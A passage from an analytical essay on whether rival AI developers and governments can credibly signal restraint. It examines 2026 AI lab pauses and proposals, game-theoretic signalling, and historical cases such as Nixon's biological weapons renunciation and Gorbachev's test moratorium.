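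Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to dismiss. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted it. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved from its training teams. Doing this merely for show would be expensive. But the company also fixed more than 18,000 security problems and built restricted computing clusters, which protect its trade secrets from theft whatever its motives. If Anthropic would have had to wait for those clusters anyway, *u* is close to 0.9 and rivals learn nothing from the delay.

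In the stag hunt from the Hold and Release game, a rival held back once it thought the other side was more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too. Assuming that only committed developers hold back in that game, the November delay is the only act in the table that would raise a rival's estimate above 50 per cent, and it would do so narrowly.

Several pauses by one company are also weaker evidence than they seem. If two pauses with *u* = 0.6 were independent evidence, they would raise the belief from 0.3 to 0.39 and then to 0.49. But whatever made an opportunist pause in August would probably make it pause again in September. If the two pauses always occurred together, the belief would stay at 0.39 after the second.

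Rivals would learn much more from a failure to pause. With *u* at 0.6, if a developer carried on after a serious accident, rivals' belief that it was committed would fall from 0.3 to about 0.10, because nine in ten committed developers would have paused. Pausing under pressure may therefore protect a company's reputation even though it earns little credit. But rivals can update their belief this way only if they know about the accident, which gives a less scrupulous company a reason to keep its accidents quiet.

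A pause is also a sunk cost, and an opportunist that was willing to pause for 11 days in September might not pause for a year when it expected to win.

### Words, offers and acts

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with 1,386 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the frontier of automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down first because, according to the letter, each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

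Signing the letter committed nobody to anything, so it was cheap talk. It could still be informative, because the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. If a company's senior researchers would welcome a joint slowdown, competitors have some reason to think they are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. This resembles Myerson's idea of a cue that shifts what players expect of one another. But most of the signatories don't decide when their companies train or release models, and those who do had not said what they would give up.

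On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He proposed three steps, which differ greatly in how much they bind his company:

- Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to alone.
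- Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, which he said would need government support.
- Coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

Only the first step is a unilateral safety commitment, and the rest are offers that depend on what someone else does. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the essay gave competitors no reason to expect Anthropic to stop training.

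*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. His answer surprised people because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and that evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Three days later, Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, and gave Meta's delayed model as an example of a company being careful on its own.

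Musk and Hassabis expressed agreement, which required nothing of them. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and his September statement added no promise to go first. Altman went further by promising to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Zuckerberg declined to endorse the plan but, unlike Musk, reported an act of restraint. A rival that judged the two by their September statements alone would still rank Musk higher.

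In his second essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law with speed limits, and described what Anthropic was already doing alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model can help build the next one, while Anthropic makes itself wait 14 days. If he thinks 60 days is the safe minimum, competition has shortened Anthropic's voluntary wait by at least 46 days. This supports the employees' claim about competitive pressure, and rivals can infer from it roughly how far Anthropic will go without them.

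OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day, 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested judging a model's power partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next piece of text. An auditor could check this number more easily than a chief executive's belief about danger, if every company used the same test text.

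OpenAI and its leaders said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, and asked other developers to commit to the same. They didn't offer to stop at a particular threshold if the others refused. They also cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards. A rival could take this as evidence that the pause was a real sacrifice. It could equally conclude that OpenAI would be reluctant to pause alone again, which makes OpenAI's conditional offers more believable than any future promise to do so.

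### Do the leaders gain from a slowdown?

Critics suspected a simpler motive, that the companies wanted to shape regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge after Amodei's second essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks regulation would let laboratories with many lawyers write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei would give a regulator enormous power without explaining how to keep that regulator honest.

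The political timing gives the critics some support. Berkowitz notes that the September statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were pressing for action on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Publicly supporting slower progress may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher law.

Anthropic later delayed a model and paused general releases before Congress had passed anything, which is roughly what Sacks had dared it to do. This partly answers him, because a leader that pauses alone lets its rivals catch up, whereas it might benefit from a rule that stopped every company.

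A company seeking a favourable law might still accept such a loss. Suppose the law would be worth 100 to it, and a six-week delay costs 4. If the delay made the company look sincere enough to raise the chance of the law passing by 5 percentage points, it would gain 1 overall. An opportunist would then pause too, so Spence's condition fails. A rival can't rule out opportunism just because the delay was expensive.

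The content of the proposed law is better evidence. A company that wanted protection from regulation would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit its liability for harm. In the newsletter post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees. But the earlier draft bill would, by Calvin's account, have overridden significant parts of state law, so competitors may wait to see which version Anthropic lobbies for.

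A pause can be just as believable when it serves the leader's own interest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that fears a disaster slows down for its own profit, and rivals can trust it for that reason. Rivals care about how long that interest will last. A leader that pauses because it fears an accident has a reason to continue until the danger has passed, but one that pauses to win support for a law loses that reason once Congress has voted.

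### Did rivals slow down?

Release dates show no sign that the pauses affected rivals' plans. In August, two competitors released models within a week of the news that OpenAI was slowing work on Astra. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*.

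If anything, Anthropic's releases came closer together. ARC Prize had results for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 39 days later. It released Claude Opus 5.5 21 days after that, on 22 September, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. OpenAI was then two days into its September pause, which it had not yet made public.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. The releases came within ten weeks of Hassabis's endorsement of Amodei's essay, and critics of Anthropic's November delay pointed to the contrast.

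These release dates are poor evidence about cause, though. Developers plan releases months ahead, so a model that came out in October was probably well under way before anyone called for a slowdown. Releases continued even at the companies that paused. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. If a pause barely shows in a company's own release dates, a rival's response to it would be even harder to detect in the rival's. Training schedules would be much more informative, but companies rarely publish them.

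The pauses were also too short to show clearly whether rivals responded. Suppose a rival releases a new model every five weeks on average, at irregular times. Even if it ignored the pause, it would release nothing in 73 per cent of 11-day periods. Over six weeks the figure falls to 30 per cent, so Anthropic's delay would be a better test. As of early December, it is too soon to judge the result.

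When two companies stop at about the same time, they may be reacting to the same events. Anthropic and OpenAI had each just had accidents with their own models, so Anthropic's August pause may not have been an answer to OpenAI's, though it looks like one. The two proposals also came on the same day, 30 November, but Anews traces OpenAI's to an essay its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, before Amodei's second part appeared. With so few cases and so many shared causes, nobody can say what a company would have done if its rival had carried on.

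In the clearest case of one company following another, OpenAI decided to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, though on narrower terms. But admitting a few outsiders is a much smaller sacrifice than falling six weeks behind, and no competitor had publicly matched Anthropic's delay by 2 December.

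## How rival states judge one-sided restraint

Governments have been judging one another's promises for much longer than the few months companies have had to judge one another's AI pauses. Political scientists have mostly studied threats, and they disagree about how much a state's past conduct affects whether its rivals believe it.

### Does a state's record matter?

Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He explained his findings with a theory from social psychology, which holds that people tend to blame conduct they dislike on the other side's character and attribute conduct they welcome to circumstances. A government welcomes a rival's retreat, so it attributes the retreat to the situation and doesn't conclude that the rival is weak. Appel (2013), in *America's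 Reputation Isn't On The Line*, quotes Mercer's later summary of his work, which included the Korean War. Mercer said that leaders did worry about their reputations, but often mistakenly.

Daryl Press, a political scientist then at Dartmouth College, reached a similar view from government archives. Britain and France gave way several times in the late 1930s. Press found that German leaders still believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. He also studied how American and British officials judged the Soviet Union during the Berlin and Cuba crises of 1958 to 1962. Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials took him more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

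Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argue that Press and Mercer looked for the effects of reputation too late, in evidence from during crises. By the time a crisis starts, leaders have already used a rival's record to judge what it cares about, so they may never mention the record. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain wouldn't fight over a colonial issue. A historian who read only the documents from after the invasion would miss this reasoning.

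They therefore tested whether a state's record affects how often others challenge it in the first place. Their data cover 2,332 military incidents, from threats to wars, between 1816 and 2001. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had given in without using force during the past ten years, and they gave more weight to recent retreats.

Countries that had backed down the year before were more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as countries that hadn't backed down for ten years, even after allowing for how often each got into disputes. States that had only watched a country back down were about 60 per cent more likely to mount a challenge. A change of leader made no clear difference. A country that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge, but backing down over other issues had a much smaller and statistically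 uncertain effect on territorial disputes.

A country that yields may be vulnerable in ways the data don't record, but the result held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because a state's record can matter by changing what others think its interests are. Even a sceptic replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks agreed that America's past behaviour probably influences its potential adversaries.

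The finding about territory is the most discouraging one for AI. If lessons from one kind of dispute carry over only weakly to another, a government that has kept its nuclear promises for decades may still have to earn trust on AI from the beginning.

### What experiments find about promises of restraint

These studies are about reputations for firmness, and a reputation for restraint may form differently. By Mercer's reasoning, it should be hard to earn and easy to lose. A government welcomes a rival's pause, so it will attribute the pause to the rival's circumstances, such as a technical fault or a shortage of chips. It dislikes a broken promise, so it will blame the rival's character.

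In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested reputations for restraint directly. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed, and threatened action if it refused. The experimenters randomly varied which side was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

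| What respondents read about China | Belief in its threat (0 to 4) | Belief in its assurance (0 to 4) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was militarily stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| It had kept its earlier deal | No effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Greater power made China's threat more believable but its promise less believable, because a stronger state has more to gain by making another demand. A good record made the promise more believable without weakening the threat. If this holds for AI, the country with the strongest systems will find it hardest to reassure others and will most need a good record.

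The effect of China's record was modest, though. A third of a point is a little over a quarter of the typical spread in people's answers, and the record explained only about 2 per cent of the differences between respondents. In the version where China broke its deal, it had also behaved more aggressively, so the effect may not be due to dishonesty alone.

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, separated the effect of a broken promise from the effect of a military build-up. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a huge military build-up. Half of them also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. The build-up was the same in both versions, so only the broken promise could explain a difference in responses.

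Mentioning the broken promise lowered respondents' belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and the share who thought they would probably believe them fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drops were 0.16 and 5 percentage points, and the 5-point drop could be due to chance. This fits Mercer's theory that people judge a rival's misconduct more harshly than a friend's. But the broken promise did not clearly reduce respondents' willingness to work with either government, so people may stop believing a state's promises and still want to deal with it. It also hurt China no more than Japan on broader measures such as trust in the government.

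Rivals can also rely on a leader's fear of punishment at home. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave the first direct evidence that voters punish leaders who make threats and then back down, a penalty known as audience costs. In his main experiment, with 1,127 American adults, disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when a president threatened force and then backed down than when he stayed out from the start. The penalty was larger when the president escalated further before backing down. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz didn't compare this penalty with the support a president loses by going to war. A president who would lose even more support by fighting will back down anyway.

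The evidence is weaker for broken promises of restraint. In an experiment published in 2015, Americans punished a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, but Takei reports that he and a colleague couldn't reproduce this result in 2023.

Audience costs can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025 about an invented country that had threatened an American military base. When its leader didn't carry out the threat, respondents expected his approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower than if he had never made it. They expected almost the same fall for a dictator (30.0 points) as for an elected leader (27.1). *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) likewise found weak evidence that democracies' threats work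 better. An American government therefore shouldn't assume that Beijing will trust its promises more because they come from elected leaders, or that Chinese leaders can break theirs without losing approval at home.

All these experiments used members of the public, who had read a few paragraphs and had nothing at stake. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to respond in the same direction, though perhaps more or less strongly.

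### Weapons given up without a treaty

States have sometimes renounced a weapon, or the testing of one, without waiting for their rivals to do the same. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defences such as vaccines. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and turned part of Fort Detrick, its main biological weapons laboratory, into a cancer research centre. The Soviet Union could see some of this, but it couldn't rule out a hidden laboratory, because much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons.

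Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their work better. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had encouraged this belief by using double agents to suggest that a secret American programme continued. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but it did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Alibek says he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no sign of weapons work.

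Nixon's promise was true, but his own government's deception helped make it unbelievable. The promise was also a weak signal of good intentions, because his advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

Mikhail Gorbachev began a moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and offered to extend it if the United States stopped testing too. In 1986, the Soviet Academy of Sciences made the moratorium much easier to check by letting scientists working with an American environmental group install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration called Gorbachev's offer propaganda, said that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests, and argued that the United States needed to test its own weapons. It continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The administration could see that the Soviet tests had stopped,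 but as in the prisoner's dilemma, that gave it no reason to stop too.

In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. He would also withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Western governments could watch these forces leave, and the Soviet Union would have needed many of them for a surprise attack on Western Europe. Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, still suggested in January 1989 that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. But by May, President George H. W. Bush was proposing cuts on both sides, and in 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe and allowed inspections.

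Bayes' rule helps to explain why the troop cuts were more persuasive than the test moratorium. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American official thinks the Soviet leaders are 20 per cent likely to have peaceful aims, and that peaceful leaders would take either step with probability 0.9. If hostile leaders would stop testing for propaganda with probability 0.8, a moratorium raises the official's estimate only to 22 per cent. If hostile leaders would withdraw the tanks with probability 0.1, a withdrawal raises the estimate from 20 to 69 per cent. Moscow's decision to let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989 also changed Western minds, so nobody can say how much the troop cuts contributed.

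The nuclear reductions of 1991 brought the quickest response. On 27 September, a few weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to do the same but didn't wait for an answer. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither side could inspect the other's work, and American officials later said that Russia hadn't fully carried out its part. Both governments feared losing control of Soviet weapons as the country broke up, so Gorbachev had reason to follow whatever he thought of Bush's sincerity.

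China made the longest-standing of these promises in October 1964, when it said on the day of its first nuclear test that it would never use nuclear weapons first. The United States has never made the same promise. Rivals can observe only whether China's forces fit the promise. For decades China had a small arsenal and was thought to store most of its warheads apart from its missiles, but it has recently built hundreds of missile silos, and in 2024 the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600 warheads. Charles Richard, the admiral then in charge of America's nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2020 that he "could drive a truck through" the policy. China has not broken its promise, but it has also never fought a war in which it was tempted to, so sixty years of compliance are weaker evidence than they seem.

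In April 2022, the United States promised to stop destroying satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. Such a test scatters debris that many countries can track, so a breach would be hard to hide. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites five months earlier, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same promise, with Russia and China among the nine. China objected that the measure didn't restrict the development or use of the weapons. More than 30 other countries have since made the promise, but most of them had no such weapons to test. The US promise was easy to believe because the United States depends heavily on satellites and had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy one, but for the same reasons its rivals could see the promise as a small sacrifice.

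In these six cases, the ease of checking a promise was a poor guide to whether rivals reciprocated. Washington could detect Soviet tests but kept testing, while Gorbachev reciprocated Bush's 1991 promise with little means of verifying it. What the rival stood to gain by reciprocating seems to matter more, which supports Press and Mercer. But six well-known cases are too few to settle the question, and the Soviet Union's economic decline affected several of them.

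### A company's pledge seen from another capital

None of these promises came from a company. A foreign government may mistake a company's pledge for the policy of its home country, much as the Chinese military researchers mentioned earlier saw AlphaGo as an extension of American power. The foreign government would then expect more restraint than the company can deliver, and might accuse Washington of bad faith if the company changed course.

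Beijing could also dismiss an American company's pledge because the US government can override it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government defence orders first. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Washington would therefore have similar grounds to discount a pause by DeepSeek or Alibaba, and might also suspect that a chip shortage was the real cause.

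Even a government that trusted one company would have to consider that company's domestic rivals. Suppose Beijing will hold back only if it thinks the United States as a whole is more than 50 per cent likely to do so, as in the stag hunt. If five American laboratories have each promised to pause, and each is 90 per cent likely to keep its word independently of the others, the chance that all five will pause is 59 per cent. If Beijing also sees a 20 per cent chance that Washington would order one of them to continue, the figure falls to 47 per cent, which is below Beijing's threshold, so it does not hold back. A public promise by the American government not to override the companies might matter more than another company's pledge.

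### Washington, Beijing and the calls to slow down

In September 2026 President Trump said roughly the opposite. After Amodei's first essay, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never "stifle" AI as leading executives urge caution*.

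Trump gives up little by making these statements, but they match his administration's policy, so a Chinese official has no obvious reason to disbelieve them. If Beijing sees the race as a game of chicken, the statements may frighten it into holding back, but if it sees the race as a stag hunt, they give it a reason to race.

Amodei's plan left room for agreements with rival governments. The Los Angeles Times reports that he ranked them by difficulty:

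1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.
4. A substantial limit on the overall pace of development, or even a pause.

He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Because the sacrifice is small, a speed limit is easier for Washington to accept, but it is also a weaker signal of restraint. The missile comparison also makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because states could count missile silos from satellite images, which can't show how fast a laboratory's models are improving.

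Analysts doubted that the two countries would make much progress. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, said that talk of an arms race turns China into an "existential adversary". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set limits on how fast the technology should advance. Chinese officials have at least as much reason to read the plan this way as the head of a company in an allied country does.

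Rival states may be more suspicious because some of the people asking for a slowdown also want to keep advanced chips from China. The United States has restricted such sales since 2022. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the controls could leave only America and its allies with the most powerful systems, at least for a time, and that this temporary lead might become a lasting one. At Davos a year later, he said that without chip sales to China, slowing down would be a matter between him and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he was confident they could work it out.

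This makes sense to an American laboratory, because the leaders can safely wait if China can't catch up quickly. But a pause by the leader helps a follower most when the follower can use the time to catch up, which chip controls are meant to prevent. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes a general form of the problem, an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps that strengthen a threat weaken the promise that goes with it. One can infer that chip controls may increase Washington's bargaining power while making Beijing doubt that it would be left alone if it agreed to slow down. A promise to ease particular controls in return for verified restraint would at least give China something to gain by complying.

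China's own statements support the same conclusion. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 opposed obstructing other countries' AI development through exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". After the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American AI restrictions on China. Both statements came before the 2026 calls to slow down, so they suggest how Beijing would read those calls but aren't responses to them.

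The two governments have agreed on narrower matters. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nearly two years later, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). Trump made his remark about brakes that same day, so Beijing had little reason to see the dialogue as a promise to slow down.

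The governments planned another exchange by November. The incident channel requires less of them than a pause would, because a country can use it without giving up any capability. If one government warned that a runaway system was attacking networks in both countries, the other could check its own networks, even if it believed nothing else its rival said about AI.
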